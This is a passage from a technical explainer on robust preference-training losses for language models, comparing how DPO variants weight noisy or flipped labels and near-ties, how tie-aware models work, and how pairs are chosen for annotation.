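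Dr. DPO, from Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, does not need a flip rate. Its loss covers the whole dataset at once:

loss = −β′ log(average of s^(1/β′)).

The weight of one pair is (1 − s) times an extra factor, which is s^(1/β′) divided by its average over the dataset. Smaller values of β′ discount contradicted labels more. In an example from the paper, one pair has log s = −0.1 and a second pair, whose label is flipped, has log s = −1.0. With β′ = 0.1, the extra factor is about 2 for the first pair and about 0 for the second. At the default of β′ = 1, the factors are 1.42 and 0.58.

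The formula favours the reweighting of the data under which the labels best match the model's predictions, so it gives less weight to labels that conflict with them. This is the opposite of what its name suggests. The name stands for "distributionally robustifying", after a branch of optimization that prepares a model for the worst plausible reweighting of its data.

Hölder-DPO, the redescending loss from Fujisawa and colleagues, adds up the following term over all pairs:

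loss = −(1 + γ)s^γ + γs^(1+γ).

Its pair weight follows from the slope of s in m, which is s(1 − s). The first term contributes a slope of −γ(1 + γ)s^γ(1 − s), and the second contributes γ(1 + γ)s^(1+γ)(1 − s). Their sum is −γ(1 + γ)s^γ(1 − s)², so the pair weight is proportional to s^γ(1 − s)², which peaks at s = γ/(γ + 2). At the default γ = 2, the peak is at s = 1/2, where the margin is zero.

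| Loss | Pair weight | m = −4 | m = −2 | m = 0 | m = 2 | m = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1 − s | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Conservative DPO, ε = 10% | 0.9 − s | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.02 | −0.08 |
| rDPO, ε = 10% | 1.125 − s | 1.11 | 1.01 | 0.63 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| Dr. DPO, β′ = 1 | s(1 − s)/0.5 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Hölder-DPO, γ = 2 | 6s²(1 − s)² | 0.002 | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.07 | 0.002 |

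The row for Dr. DPO assumes that s averages 0.5 over the dataset, as it does when training starts. A factor shared by all pairs only changes the size of the training steps, so the relative values within each row matter more than their overall size.

DPO, conservative DPO and rDPO give the most weight to labels that contradict the model's preference, while Dr. DPO and Hölder-DPO give the most weight to pairs where the model's margin is near zero. Under Hölder-DPO, a label at a margin of −4 has 0.5% of the weight of a label at zero. These two losses therefore discount suspected flips, but they give near-ties more weight, relative to the rest of the data, than DPO does.

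Giving little weight to labels the model contradicts also causes a problem when the model is wrong. If the model favours the worse answer by a margin of 4, the correct label has a weight of 0.98 in DPO but 0.002 in Hölder-DPO, where it can barely correct the model. Tukey's biweight had a similar problem with the six readings, where a poor starting point could leave the estimate stuck.

### The redescending theorem and its assumption

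Fujisawa and colleagues call a preference loss redescending if the influence of a flipped pair tends to zero as the model's reward for the labelled loser grows without limit. They prove that this influence is proportional to the pair's average push on the model, so it depends on how the pair weight behaves as the margin goes to minus infinity. With ε = 10%, the weight tends to 1 in DPO, 0.9 in conservative DPO and 1.125 in rDPO. In IPO, a related method with a squared-error loss, it grows without limit. In Hölder-DPO it tends to zero. They conclude that Hölder-DPO is the only redescending loss among those they compare, which also include Dr. DPO.

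The table contradicts this for Dr. DPO, whose weight also falls towards zero. The disagreement arises because Fujisawa and colleagues' proof divides the weight of each flipped pair by an average over the flipped pairs alone. The scaled weights of the flipped pairs therefore average one, however implausible their labels are. In Wu and colleagues' gradient, the average runs over the whole dataset, and the clean pairs keep it well above zero. With that formula, Dr. DPO is also redescending, although its weight falls more slowly than Hölder-DPO's.

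To extend the result beyond tiny amounts of contamination, Fujisawa and colleagues assume "tail contamination", which means that a correct model assigns very low probability to the flipped labels. Formally, the average of s^γ over those labels must be close to zero under that model.

Near-ties violate this assumption. A correct model gives a flipped label on a pair with gap d the probability σ(−d). With γ = 2, the quantity that should be close to zero is:

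| Gap | Probability of the flipped label | Its square |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 45% | 0.20 |
| 1 | 27% | 0.07 |
| 3 | 5% | 0.002 |

Under a correct model, the value for a flipped label is at most 0.25, reached when the gap is zero, so a flip on a near-tie violates the assumption almost as badly as any flip can. The assumption is reasonable if annotators mislabel only clear cases. In their test on film reviews, Fujisawa and colleagues made it easier to satisfy by dropping all pairs whose scores differed by 0.1 or less before flipping any labels.

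The same assumption supports a formula for estimating the contamination rate without any clean data. After training, it compares three averages over the dataset and simplifies to

estimated rate = 1 − (average of s) · (average of s^γ) / (average of s^(1+γ)).

If a share ε of the labels have s = 0 and the rest have s = 1, the formula returns exactly ε. But suppose no labels are flipped, half the pairs are so clear that s = 1, and the other half are ties with s = 0.5. With γ = 2, the three averages are 0.75, 0.625 and 0.5625, and the estimated contamination rate is 17%. The method then flags that share of the data, starting with the lowest values of s, so every flagged pair is a tie. A high estimate can therefore mean that a dataset has many wrong labels or many close calls.

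### Where each loss settles on a 60-to-40 pair

Suppose that 60% of annotators prefer answer A to answer B, which corresponds to a gap of 0.41. The margin that training reaches under each loss follows from the pair weights. This calculation is derived from the published losses rather than taken from the papers. It assumes that the model can fit each pair freely, so the margin on this pair depends only on its own labels.

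Let m be the margin in favour of A, let s = σ(m), and let W(m) be the pair weight. Labels for A push the margin up with weight W(m). Labels for B push it down with weight W(−m), because the model's margin for those labels is −m. The margin settles where the two sides balance:

0.6 · W(m) = 0.4 · W(−m).

For DPO this becomes 0.6(1 − s) = 0.4s, so s = 0.6 and m = log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. The model learns the true split. The other losses give different results:

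| Loss | Share for A that the model learns | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 60% | 0.41 |
| Conservative DPO, ε = 10% | 58% | 0.32 |
| rDPO, ε = 10% | 62.5% | 0.51 |
| Dr. DPO, β′ = 1 | approaches 100% | no finite value |
| Hölder-DPO, γ = 1 | 60% | 0.41 |
| Hölder-DPO, γ = 2 | approaches 100% | no finite value |

Conservative DPO and rDPO make the same assumption about flips but move the margin in opposite directions. If 10% of labels are flipped at random, a true split of 62.5 to 37.5 in favour of response A appears in the data as 60 to 40. rDPO corrects for the flips and recovers 62.5%, while conservative DPO in effect applies them a second time and arrives at 58%. If there are no flips and the true split is 60 to 40, both are wrong, but only slightly. DPO and both variants still favour A.

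Flipping labels at the same rate on every pair shrinks the reward gaps that plain DPO estimates. But if that rate is below 50%, the answer people prefer more often still gets most of the labels on average, so a model that can fit each pair freely and has enough data will still rank the answers correctly.

Hölder-DPO with γ = 2 never reaches a balance. Its weight is the same at m and −m, so the net push is

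0.6 · 6s²(1 − s)² − 0.4 · 6s²(1 − s)² = 1.2s²(1 − s)²,

which is positive at every margin. The margin keeps growing until the model is certain that A is better. A majority of 51% would have the same effect, only more slowly. Dr. DPO at its default setting does this too, since its weight is also symmetric.

Whether this happens depends on γ. Below 2, the margin settles at 0.41/(2 − γ), which is 0.41 at γ = 1 and 0.81 at γ = 1.5. At γ = 1 the loss is s² − 2s, or (1 − s)² − 1, which is the Brier score minus 1. The Brier score is a squared error that weather forecasters use to judge predicted probabilities. Its average is lowest when the predicted probability equals the true frequency, so the model learns 60%. Above 2, the result depends on the model's starting margin. With γ = 4, a model that starts above −0.20 becomes certain of A, and one that starts below it becomes certain of B, against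 the majority. Fujisawa and colleagues tested values of γ up to 8.

The push towards certainty comes from an approximation in the training objective. The robust divergence behind Hölder-DPO includes a term that sums over all possible outcomes, including those that did not occur. Fujisawa and colleagues estimate this term from the observed labels alone, and they list the coarseness of the approximation among the limitations of their method. But a single pair has only two possible labels, so one can write out the sum exactly:

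loss = −(1 + γ)s^γ + γ[s^(1+γ) + (1 − s)^(1+γ)].

At γ = 2, the pair weight is then 6s(1 − s)². It still falls to zero for labels the model strongly contradicts, so the loss is still redescending. On the 60-to-40 pair, the balance is 0.6 · s(1 − s)² = 0.4 · (1 − s)s², which gives s = 0.6. The model learns the true split, and the same holds for every other positive value of γ. However, this loss protects less against wrong labels. At a margin of −4, the weight is 14% of its value at zero, compared with 0.5% for the published version. A loss can therefore discount labels the model strongly contradicts without exaggerating the preference in close pairs, at least when the model fits each pair freely.

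Unlike this calculation, actual training would normally stop long before the model became certain, because the push in the published Hölder-DPO shrinks quickly, from 0.075 at a margin of zero to 0.0004 at a margin of 4. Im and Li, in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, therefore analyse a finite number of training steps rather than the end point. They describe how performance on new data declines as mislabelling and uncertainty increase, for a family of losses that includes DPO and IPO.

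Most datasets also have a single label per pair, so the 60-to-40 calculation applies only to groups of pairs that the model treats alike. If the model can memorise each label, DPO keeps increasing the margin without limit, because no opposing label counteracts it. The same is true of rDPO, where the weight never falls below 0.125 and the loss has no lower limit. Conservative DPO stops at a margin of 2.2.

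The calculation is the same whether the 40% barely cared or held a firm opposing view, so Hölder-DPO at γ = 2 pushes towards certainty in both cases. Fujisawa and colleagues acknowledge that this rests on a value judgement that the majority opinion is the true target and minority opinions are noise to filter out. They consider this reasonable for instruction following or removing toxic content, but potentially harmful in areas such as opinion formation, where they recommend methods that account for underrepresented groups.

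### What a single label can reveal about a flip

The losses above apply one formula to every pair. Other methods try to estimate how reliable each label is. *ROPO* (2024) reduces the weight of pairs whose labels look uncertain, and *RE-PO* infers the probability that each label is correct. The limit that Luo and colleagues proved for single labels restricts how accurate these estimates can be.

When flipped and correct labels are equally likely, the best test calls a label flipped if it favours the worse answer. It raises a false alarm when a correct label favours the worse answer. It misses a flip when the annotator originally chose the worse answer, because the flipped label then favours the better one. Either way, the chance of an error at a known gap d is

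σ(−|d|) = 1/(1 + exp(|d|)).

At a gap of 0.5, the best test is wrong 38% of the time, close to the 50% of a coin toss. Its error rate falls to 12% at a gap of 2 and 0.7% at a gap of 5. A better model or larger dataset can't reduce these error rates, because the test already assumes the true gap is known.

Real datasets usually contain fewer flips than correct labels, which makes small gaps even less useful. With a contamination rate of 10%, gaps of 0.5 and 2 are both below the threshold of 2.2 calculated earlier, so accepting every label makes the fewest errors but misses every flip. At a gap of 5, the rule with the fewest errors rejects contradictory labels and catches more than 99% of the flips.

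The errors also add up across a dataset. If 20 pairs each have a gap of 2 and an even chance of a flipped label, the best test classifies all 20 labels correctly only 8% of the time. This is why Luo and colleagues need gaps above log n to find every flip in n pairs. At a gap of log n, the chance of an error on one pair is less than 1/n. With a slightly larger gap, the sum of these chances over all n pairs tends to zero as n grows.

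### How reliability weights can reverse a label

Luo and colleagues' own method, RW-DPO, tries to correct only those labels that a model can reasonably dispute. With the reliability weight w introduced earlier, the probability of the observed label is

ws + (1 − w)(1 − s).

This is Copas's model with a separate error rate of 1 − w for every pair. At w = 1 the pair trains the model as it would in DPO. At w = 0.5 the label is uninformative and the pair has no effect. Below 0.5 the pair pushes the model toward the rejected answer, and at w = 0 training proceeds as if the annotator had chosen that answer.

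If every pair had a freely adjustable weight w, training could discount any label that conflicted with the model's predictions. A penalty on −log w prevents this. It is steep near w = 1, so pairs whose labels match the model's predictions or conflict with them only mildly keep their full weight. The penalty becomes flatter as w falls and is flat below a chosen saturation weight. Below that point, reducing a pair's weight further adds no penalty, and the next update sets the weight to zero.

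After the initial DPO fit, the method divides all margins by a robust measure of their spread, the same multiple of the median distance that served as the unit for the six readings. A setting called the cut determines how many of these units a model must disagree by before a weight starts to fall. With a cut of 1 and a saturation weight of 0.3, which Luo and colleagues use for finding flips in simulations, the update formula gives three possible outcomes:

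| Standardised margin | Reliability weight after repeated updates | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | stays at 1 | the label counts in full |
| −1.5 | falls to 0.71 and stays there | the label counts for less |
| −3 | 0.67, 0.56, 0.50, 0.44, 0.37, 0.24, then 0 | the label is reversed |

These figures assume a fixed margin, but in the full method the model trains between updates, which changes its margins. At this setting, reversal begins at a standardised margin of about −1.87.

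A reliability weight of w = 0.71 is a much stronger discount than it seems. If one unit of spread equals a margin of 1, a pair at −1.5 has a pair weight of 0.82 in DPO. With w = 0.71, that falls to 0.17, because the error model, like Copas's, itself discounts contradictory labels.

This scheme handles near-ties well. A model that has learned a near-tie correctly has a margin close to zero, so it never contradicts either label strongly enough to pass the cut. But if the model comes to favour the majority's answer on a contested pair by a wide enough margin, RW-DPO converts the minority's labels into votes for the majority, whereas a filter would only remove them.

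Luo and colleagues prove that the method works even when a fixed share of the labels is flipped, however large the dataset becomes. Their guarantee is for a simplified setting with these conditions:

- The gap is a linear function of a fixed number of features.
- Every label is either fully reliable or flipped, with nothing in between.
- Gaps grow faster than log n as the dataset grows, and few pairs lie close to a tie.
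- The initial DPO fit points in nearly the right direction.
- The cut shrinks towards zero.

Under these conditions, after any fixed number of rounds, the direction of the estimated preference approaches the true direction. The share of flipped labels that the method misses tends to zero, and so does the share of correct labels that it flags.

The condition on gaps is hard to satisfy. In a real dataset, most gaps would have to be large compared with log n, but people do not become more decisive when a developer collects more data, and the small retest described earlier suggested far smaller gaps. The theorem also does not show that more rounds help, since its bound on the error in direction grows at least 3.4-fold with each round. The guarantee does not cover the settings that Luo and colleagues use for language models. Under those settings, disputed labels keep a reliability weight above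 0.5, so the method discounts labels but never reverses them.

The condition on the initial fit matters most for systematic mistakes. Suppose annotators should prefer the more accurate answer but choose the longer one whenever length and accuracy conflict, which happens in 30% of pairs. Then 30% of labels are flipped, but every label agrees with a simple preference for length. DPO can learn that preference perfectly, so the fitted model contradicts none of the labels and RW-DPO has nothing to correct. Luo and colleagues describe the general case, in which flips that depend on the features of the answers pull DPO towards a wrong direction and RW-DPO stays close to that direction. Random flips are less harmful in this respect. In a symmetric linear model with unlimited data, they shrink DPO's estimates but leave the direction unchanged.

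Even when all the conditions hold, the guarantee covers only the direction of the preference, which determines how the model ranks answers, and not the scale, which determines how large the gaps are. On very clear pairs, annotators choose the better answer almost every time whether the gap is 8 or 16, so those labels contain almost no information about the scale. Luo and colleagues point out that the scale can be estimated only from how often people choose the worse answer on close pairs. Flipped labels on close pairs look exactly like these honest choices, and they bias any estimate of the scale. A very small cut gives the strongest guarantee of catching flips, but it also flags correct labels on close pairs, the only pairs useful for estimating the scale.

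## How much a close comparison can teach

Under the Bradley-Terry model, labels on close pairs are the least reliable in a preference dataset and also among the most informative. A single vote on a near-tie is poor evidence of which answer is better, but many such votes give a more precise estimate of the gap in quality between the two answers than the same number of votes on a clear pair.

### What a label reveals about the gap

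Statisticians use Fisher information to measure how precisely data can determine an unknown quantity. Let p = σ(d) be the chance that an annotator picks answer A when its gap over answer B is d. A small change in d changes p at the rate p(1 − p), which is the slope of the logistic function. The variance of a single label is also p(1 − p). Fisher information is the squared slope divided by the variance:

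[p(1 − p)]² / [p(1 − p)] = p(1 − p).

After n independent votes on the same pair, the standard error of the estimated gap is roughly 1/√(n · p(1 − p)).

| Gap | Chance of a vote for A | Information per vote | Standard error after 100 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.02 | 0.75 |

Close pairs score highly because their vote shares are sensitive to the gap. If the gap grows from 0 to 0.5, A's expected share rises from 50% to 62%. If it grows from 4 to 4.5, the share rises only from 98.2% to 98.9%.

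A single vote on a close pair, however, gives little evidence about which answer is better. Suppose an analyst knows that the gap is either +0.2 or −0.2 and considers both equally likely. One vote for A raises the probability that A is better from 50% to 55%. If the gap were either +4 or −4, the same vote would raise it to 98%.

Telling a 55-to-45 preference (a gap of 0.2) from an even split takes about 780 votes, at the usual 5% false-alarm rate and 80% chance of detection. At a gap of 1, about 35 votes are enough. For small gaps d, the number needed grows as 1/d², so halving the gap quadruples it. Preference datasets have far fewer than 780 votes per pair. With five votes on a pair at a gap of 0.2, the majority favours the better answer only 59% of the time.

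### Pooling weak evidence across pairs

A reward model does not need hundreds of votes per pair because it does not estimate each gap separately. The classical Bradley-Terry model gives every competitor its own score, so every competitor has to play many games, but most answers in a preference dataset appear in only one comparison. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, ask whether the model is sound when answers outnumber comparisons, and derive an error bound for neural networks that score answers by their features. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) likewise describes modern reward modelling as Bradley-Terry regression.

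In the simplest regression, an answer's score is a weighted sum of its features. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, give the Fisher information about the weights as

I = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) xᵢxᵢᵀ,

where xᵢ is the difference between the features of the two answers in pair i. Every pair adds to the same matrix. Suppose 800 prompts each have one answer that is slightly more concise than the other, with a gap of 0.2. One vote on each of these pairs provides as much information about the value of concision as 800 votes on a single pair. Each label is close to a coin toss, but together they are enough to detect the preference.

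The formula also shows that a near-tie adds almost nothing to the sum when the two answers are almost identical, because x is then close to zero, however evenly the votes split. The two replies to the story game differ only in wording, so they are probably an example. When answers differ on a single feature with a weight of 1, the information about that weight is x²p(1 − p). This is 0.01 at a gap of 0.2, peaks at 0.44 near a gap of 2.4, and falls to 0.09 at a gap of 6. About 44 labels at a gap of 0.2 therefore provide as much information as one label at 2.4.

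Near-ties are far more informative when each answer is much better in a different respect. Suppose accuracy and clarity each have a weight of 1, and A leads by 3 on accuracy while B leads by 3 on clarity, so the overall gap is zero. Raising the weight of accuracy to 1.2 would widen the gap to 0.6 and increase A's share of the votes from 50% to 65%. In a pair where A leads by 3 on both, the same change would raise A's share only from 99.75% to 99.86%. Votes therefore reveal how people trade accuracy against clarity when the pair is close, and hardly at all when one answer is better in every way. A developer who drops all close pairs removes many uninformative ones, but also loses most of the evidence about such trade-offs.

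### What happens to the fit when only clear pairs remain

As Luo and colleagues pointed out, the scale of the estimated gaps depends on how often people choose the worse answer. If 100 pairs each have a gap of 5 and one label, there is a 51% chance that people choose the better answer in every pair. When that happens, doubling every weight in the model always improves the fit, so the estimated gaps grow without limit. In practice, developers stop training early or penalise large weights, so the size of the gaps depends on when they stop or how strong the penalty is.

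Filtering pairs by their votes also biases the labels that remain. Suppose three annotators judge each pair independently and the developer keeps only unanimous pairs. If the true gap between A and B is d, the odds that a single vote favors A are exp(d), so the odds that a unanimous vote favors A are exp(3d). At a gap of 1, people prefer A 73% of the time, but A wins 95% of the unanimous pairs. A model trained on the winners of those pairs would estimate every gap, including the small ones, at three times its true size.

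This bias does not change the ranking of the answers, so it does no harm if the model only has to pick the best of several candidates. It matters in DPO and reinforcement learning, where tripling every reward has the same effect as cutting the drift penalty β to a third. A filter that uses only features of the answers avoids the bias if the model is otherwise correct, although it may still remove the pairs that determine the scale.

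Chen and colleagues found a similar overconfidence in a translation model. They generated 32 English translations of each Chinese sentence and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic measure of quality. They treated the best and worst translations as a clear pair, and the two different translations with the closest scores as a tie. After ordinary DPO on about 16,000 clear pairs, with β = 0.1, the model's margins on new tied pairs averaged 0.7 but had a standard deviation of 13.2. A margin of 13 means near certainty, so although the model had no consistent bias on ties, it strongly favoured one translation in most of them.

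Adding an equal number of ties to ordinary DPO reduced that standard deviation to 4.8, but the average margin on clear pairs also fell, from 8.2 to 2.4. The standard deviation on ties was 1.6 times the average margin on clear pairs before the change and 2.0 times afterwards. By this comparison, the model became less confident on both ties and clear pairs without getting better at telling them apart. Ordinary DPO still treated one translation in each pair as the winner, so the training signal did not show which pairs were ties.

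### Choosing which pairs to send to annotators

If close pairs are informative, developers might seek them out to label. In active learning, an algorithm picks the examples that annotators see. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue for picking near-ties. Their algorithm keeps a confidence interval for each gap and collects another vote on the pair whose interval extends furthest across zero. A pair with an estimated gap of 0.1 ± 0.5 needs more votes, but a pair at 2 ± 1.5 doesn't, because its direction is already clear.

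They prove that this can save many labels. In their example, n pairs have unrelated features. One pair has a small gap ε, and the rest have a gap of 1. A standard rule that uses only the width of the intervals needs on the order of n/ε² labels to get every direction right, while their rule needs about n + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, that is roughly 200 labels instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

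The result depends on the goal of ranking every pair correctly. Under that goal, a mistake at a gap of 0.1 counts as much as a mistake at a gap of 5, although choosing the slightly worse answer makes very little difference to a user. Zhao and Jun do not settle how the accuracy of a reward model affects the language model trained with it.

Experiments suggest that closeness alone is a poor criterion for selecting pairs. Shen and colleagues compared eight selection rules on answers from three language models, using existing reward models in place of human annotators. D-optimal design gave the most accurate and stable results, beating both a rule that picked the pairs closest to 50% and one that picked those with the largest predicted gap. It chooses the set of pairs that maximises the determinant of the information matrix I, which favours pairs that are uncertain and varied in their features.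 The closest-pair rule improved most when annotators could compare answers to different prompts, probably because two answers to the same prompt with nearly equal scores are often alike, while answers to different prompts differ in many respects.

A biased judge also has the most influence on near-ties. Suppose an AI judge adds 0.5 to the score of the longer answer. If people find the two answers equal, this raises the longer answer's share of the labels from 50% to 62%, but if the scores already differ by 4, the share hardly changes. Because labels on close pairs are sensitive to small differences in score, they are informative about both human preferences and the judge's bias.

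Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, subtract the part of the information that could reflect either. The remainder is

A − C D⁻¹ Cᵀ,

where A is the information about human preferences if the bias were known, D is the information about the bias, and C measures the overlap. Checking the judge against people on a random sample does not solve the problem, because errors that cancel out in that sample may no longer cancel among the pairs an algorithm selects. The researchers tested 17 judges on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous chatbots. Selecting pairs by the adjusted information reduced the average loss from imperfect reward estimates by 29.1%, compared with a matched method that ignored the bias.

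Other work favours pairs with wide gaps in quality. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, generated answers with 30 language models and had another model judge the selected pairs. Two rules that selected pairs with large predicted differences in quality produced better models than the established rules they tested, including one that tends to pair two answers that both look strong. The two rules matched or beat earlier methods with as little as one-sixth of the data. The researchers measured performance on benchmarks, not the accuracy of estimated gaps, so their result does not refute the calculation of Fisher information. But it does show that the most useful pairs for measuring a preference are not necessarily the ones that most improve a model.

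By contrast, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, found that active selection raised win rates little, if at all, over random selection when DPO used fresh answers from the model being trained. Their rule chose prompts the model was uncertain about but then took the pairs with the largest margins, so the result is weak evidence about close pairs.

*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) offers a possible explanation for the conflicting results. The researchers trained models with labels that show which of two preferences is stronger. The weaker preference sets the margin that the model should exceed on the stronger one, and only the stronger one directly trains the model. In one version, every pair took the stronger role equally often. In another, the researchers matched pairs at random, so strong preferences took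 that role more often.

On UltraFeedback, equal representation gave the highest accuracy at predicting held-out preferences, about 8 percentage points above the nearest baseline, while random matching gave the best generated text. So close pairs may deserve more weight when training a model to rank answers than when training one to write them. But the scores behind these labels came from language models, so the experiment does not establish this for human preferences.

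### Models that give ties their own probability

The Bradley-Terry model has no outcome for "about the same", so developers who use it must either discard ties or force them into wins. Statisticians solved this problem decades ago. In 1967 P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper assumed that a judge cannot perceive differences below some threshold α and declares a tie when the perceived difference is smaller. This gives

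P(A wins) = σ(d − α),
P(B wins) = σ(−d − α),
P(tie) = 1 − σ(d − α) − σ(−d − α).

Roger Davidson took a different approach in 1970. He wanted the odds of A winning over B winning to remain exp(d), as in the Bradley-Terry model, and made the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two winning probabilities. With a parameter ν that controls how common ties are, his model is

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d) + 2ν exp(−d/2)),
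P(tie) = 2ν exp(−d/2) · P(A wins).

At ν = 1, Davidson's model gives the same probabilities as two independent votes, each at half the gap, with a tie whenever the votes disagree.

Chen and colleagues built both models into DPO and set their parameters so that two equally good answers tie half the time. The models then differ mainly at large gaps:

| Gap | Chance of a tie, Rao-Kupper | Chance of a tie, Davidson |
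|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 42% | 47% |
| 2 | 25% | 39% |
| 4 | 5% | 21% |

When the model's margin is 2, a tie label pulls it back towards zero with a weight of 0.67 in the Rao-Kupper version and 0.23 in the Davidson version.

The researchers tested these losses on two translation tasks and on summaries of Reddit posts. When they added ties to ordinary DPO, performance fell at almost every level of drift from the reference model. This supports the common practice of dropping close pairs when the loss cannot represent a tie. Models trained with either of the two new losses on both clear pairs and ties performed about as well as models trained with DPO on clear pairs alone, and they stayed closer to the reference model.

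The new losses also helped the models recognise ties. For a test on new translations, the researchers classified each pair as a win or a tie with the Rao-Kupper formula:

| Training, with β = 0.1 | Clear pairs classified correctly | Ties classified correctly | Spread on ties ÷ average margin on clear pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 87% | 33% | 1.6 |
| DPO, clear pairs and ties | 72% | 62% | 2.0 |
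| Rao-Kupper DPO, clear pairs and ties | 75% | 72% | 0.4 |

The last column, calculated from the published margins, shows that the Rao-Kupper version separated ties from clear cases rather than just shrinking all its margins. The test used new sentences, so the result is also evidence that a language model can generalise from one set of close pairs to another, as pooling requires.

Chen and colleagues identified these ties with automatic scores, though, not human judgments. For the translation tasks they used pairs with similar BLEURT scores, and for the summaries they used the pairs with the smallest margins under a model already trained by DPO. They knew of no substantial preference dataset with human-labelled ties at the time, and they noted that annotation guidelines usually rule ties out.

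### Learning from grades

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) models the whole scale of preference grades, including ties, as ordered categories separated by thresholds. If ζₖ is the upper threshold for a grade, the chance of that grade or a lower one is σ(ζₖ − d). The middle band, between ζ₋₁ and ζ₁, stands for "about equal". With only these two thresholds, placed at −α and α, the model is the same as Rao and Kupper's. The model learns the thresholds along with the rewards, whereas earlier methods set the distance between grades by hand. For Llama 2, for example, Meta tried requiring margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0.

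Detailed grades reduce the statistical advantage of close pairs, although they do not make close pairs less useful. With a Rao-Kupper threshold of 1.1, adding a tie option raises the information per label from 0.25 to 0.28 at a gap of zero, and from 0.02 to 0.05 at a gap of 4. If annotators used an infinitely fine scale consistently, every label would provide 0.33, whatever the gap. Clear pairs lose information about the size of the gap mainly because a yes-or-no label cannot record it.

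Afsharrad and colleagues compared their method with three hand-tuned ones on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, using three base models and two benchmarks. Their best version, which uses the same thresholds in both directions, had the highest overall score in 7 of the 12 comparisons. On one benchmark, a model trained with this version on HelpSteer2 made 282 errors with an average margin of 0.5, while an ordinary Bradley-Terry model made 433 with an average margin of 3.8. Making fewer errors is a clear improvement, but the smaller margin is harder to interpret because the new method penalises large thresholds and may shrink all its scores.

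That penalty, like close pairs, is needed to keep the model's rewards and thresholds from growing without limit. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if a model places every training pair in the correct band, multiplying all its rewards and thresholds by the same factor always lowers the loss, so without a penalty there is no finite best fit. Labels that disagree with the model's best guess normally keep the fit finite, and they are most common near the boundaries between grades.

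### What a draw means in arena voting

All of these models treat a tie as evidence of a small gap. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a related assumption on three datasets from Chatbot Arena, where 30–40% of comparisons end in a draw. As in chess, a draw moves the two chatbots' ratings closer together, as if it showed that they were equally capable.

The researchers ran four rating systems with and without these updates and used the ratings to predict the next result. Ignoring draws improved accuracy by a relative 0.5% to 3%, even though the systems still had to predict draws. Leaving out the same number of randomly chosen results made no difference. Draws were about equally common whether the chatbots' ratings were close or far apart, though slightly rarer in the most unequal tenth of match-ups.

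Draws depended more on the prompt. Tang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 grade 3,000 prompts for difficulty and subjectivity, and found that draws were 37% more likely on the easiest prompts and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. For example, if someone asks for the capital of France, a weak chatbot and a strong one will probably both give the right answer.

This is a good reason not to treat a draw as evidence that two chatbots are equally capable. It is a much weaker argument against using ties in preference training, where the label concerns two particular answers. If both answers to an easy question are correct, the gap between them is small, and a tie is an accurate label. But such answers are often nearly the same, so comparing them reveals little about what people value. A draw between two very different answers to a hard prompt could reveal much more, provided the voters found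 them equally good and were not just unable to judge.

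## Experiments with deliberately flipped labels

The proofs for losses that discount contradicted labels apply to simplified models. To test whether these losses help real language models, researchers need data in which they know which labels are wrong. They create it by taking pairs whose labels they trust and swapping the winner and loser in a known share of them. They then train a model with each loss on this data and compare the results. The share is usually between 10% and 40%, because at 50% the labels would carry no information.

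With a record of the swaps, researchers can check how much the flips reduce quality under each loss, and whether a method discounts the flipped pairs or other ones. They usually measure quality by win rate, the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 or a reward model prefers the trained model's answers to an opponent's. A falling win rate against a fixed opponent shows that the flips are harming the trained model. But if the opponent is a model trained by DPO on the same flipped labels, a method's win rate can rise as flips increase simply because DPO gets worse.

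### Hölder-DPO on film reviews and dialogue

Fujisawa and colleagues ran a tightly controlled version of this test. They took the first 20 tokens (words or word pieces) of film reviews, had the small language model GPT-2 large write four continuations of each, and paired the continuations in all six possible ways. They scored the texts with a sentiment classifier and labelled the higher-scoring text in each pair the winner. After dropping pairs whose scores differed by 0.1 or less, they had 10,000 pairs for training and 2,000 for evaluation. They flipped 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the training labels at random and used the same classifier to score what the trained models wrote. Hölder-DPO had the highest average score at every rate, and its score fell only slightly as the rate rose.

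The method's estimates of the contamination rate, which set how many pairs it flags, were accurate up to a true rate of 20% and then fell behind. At 40%, the results depended on the setting γ:

| γ | Average score | Estimated rate | Flagged pairs that were flipped | Flipped pairs that were flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.898 | 25% | 64% | 40% |
| 2 (default) | 0.942 | 24% | 93% | 55% |
| 4 | 0.945 | 31% | 89% | 69% |
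| 6 | 0.956 | 41% | 83% | 86% |
| 8 | 0.947 | 44% | 79% | 86% |

The last column is calculated from the two before it. With the default setting, most of the method's flags are correct, but it misses almost half of the flips. A γ of 6 gives the best score, but a developer who does not know the true flip rate has no obvious way to choose that value.

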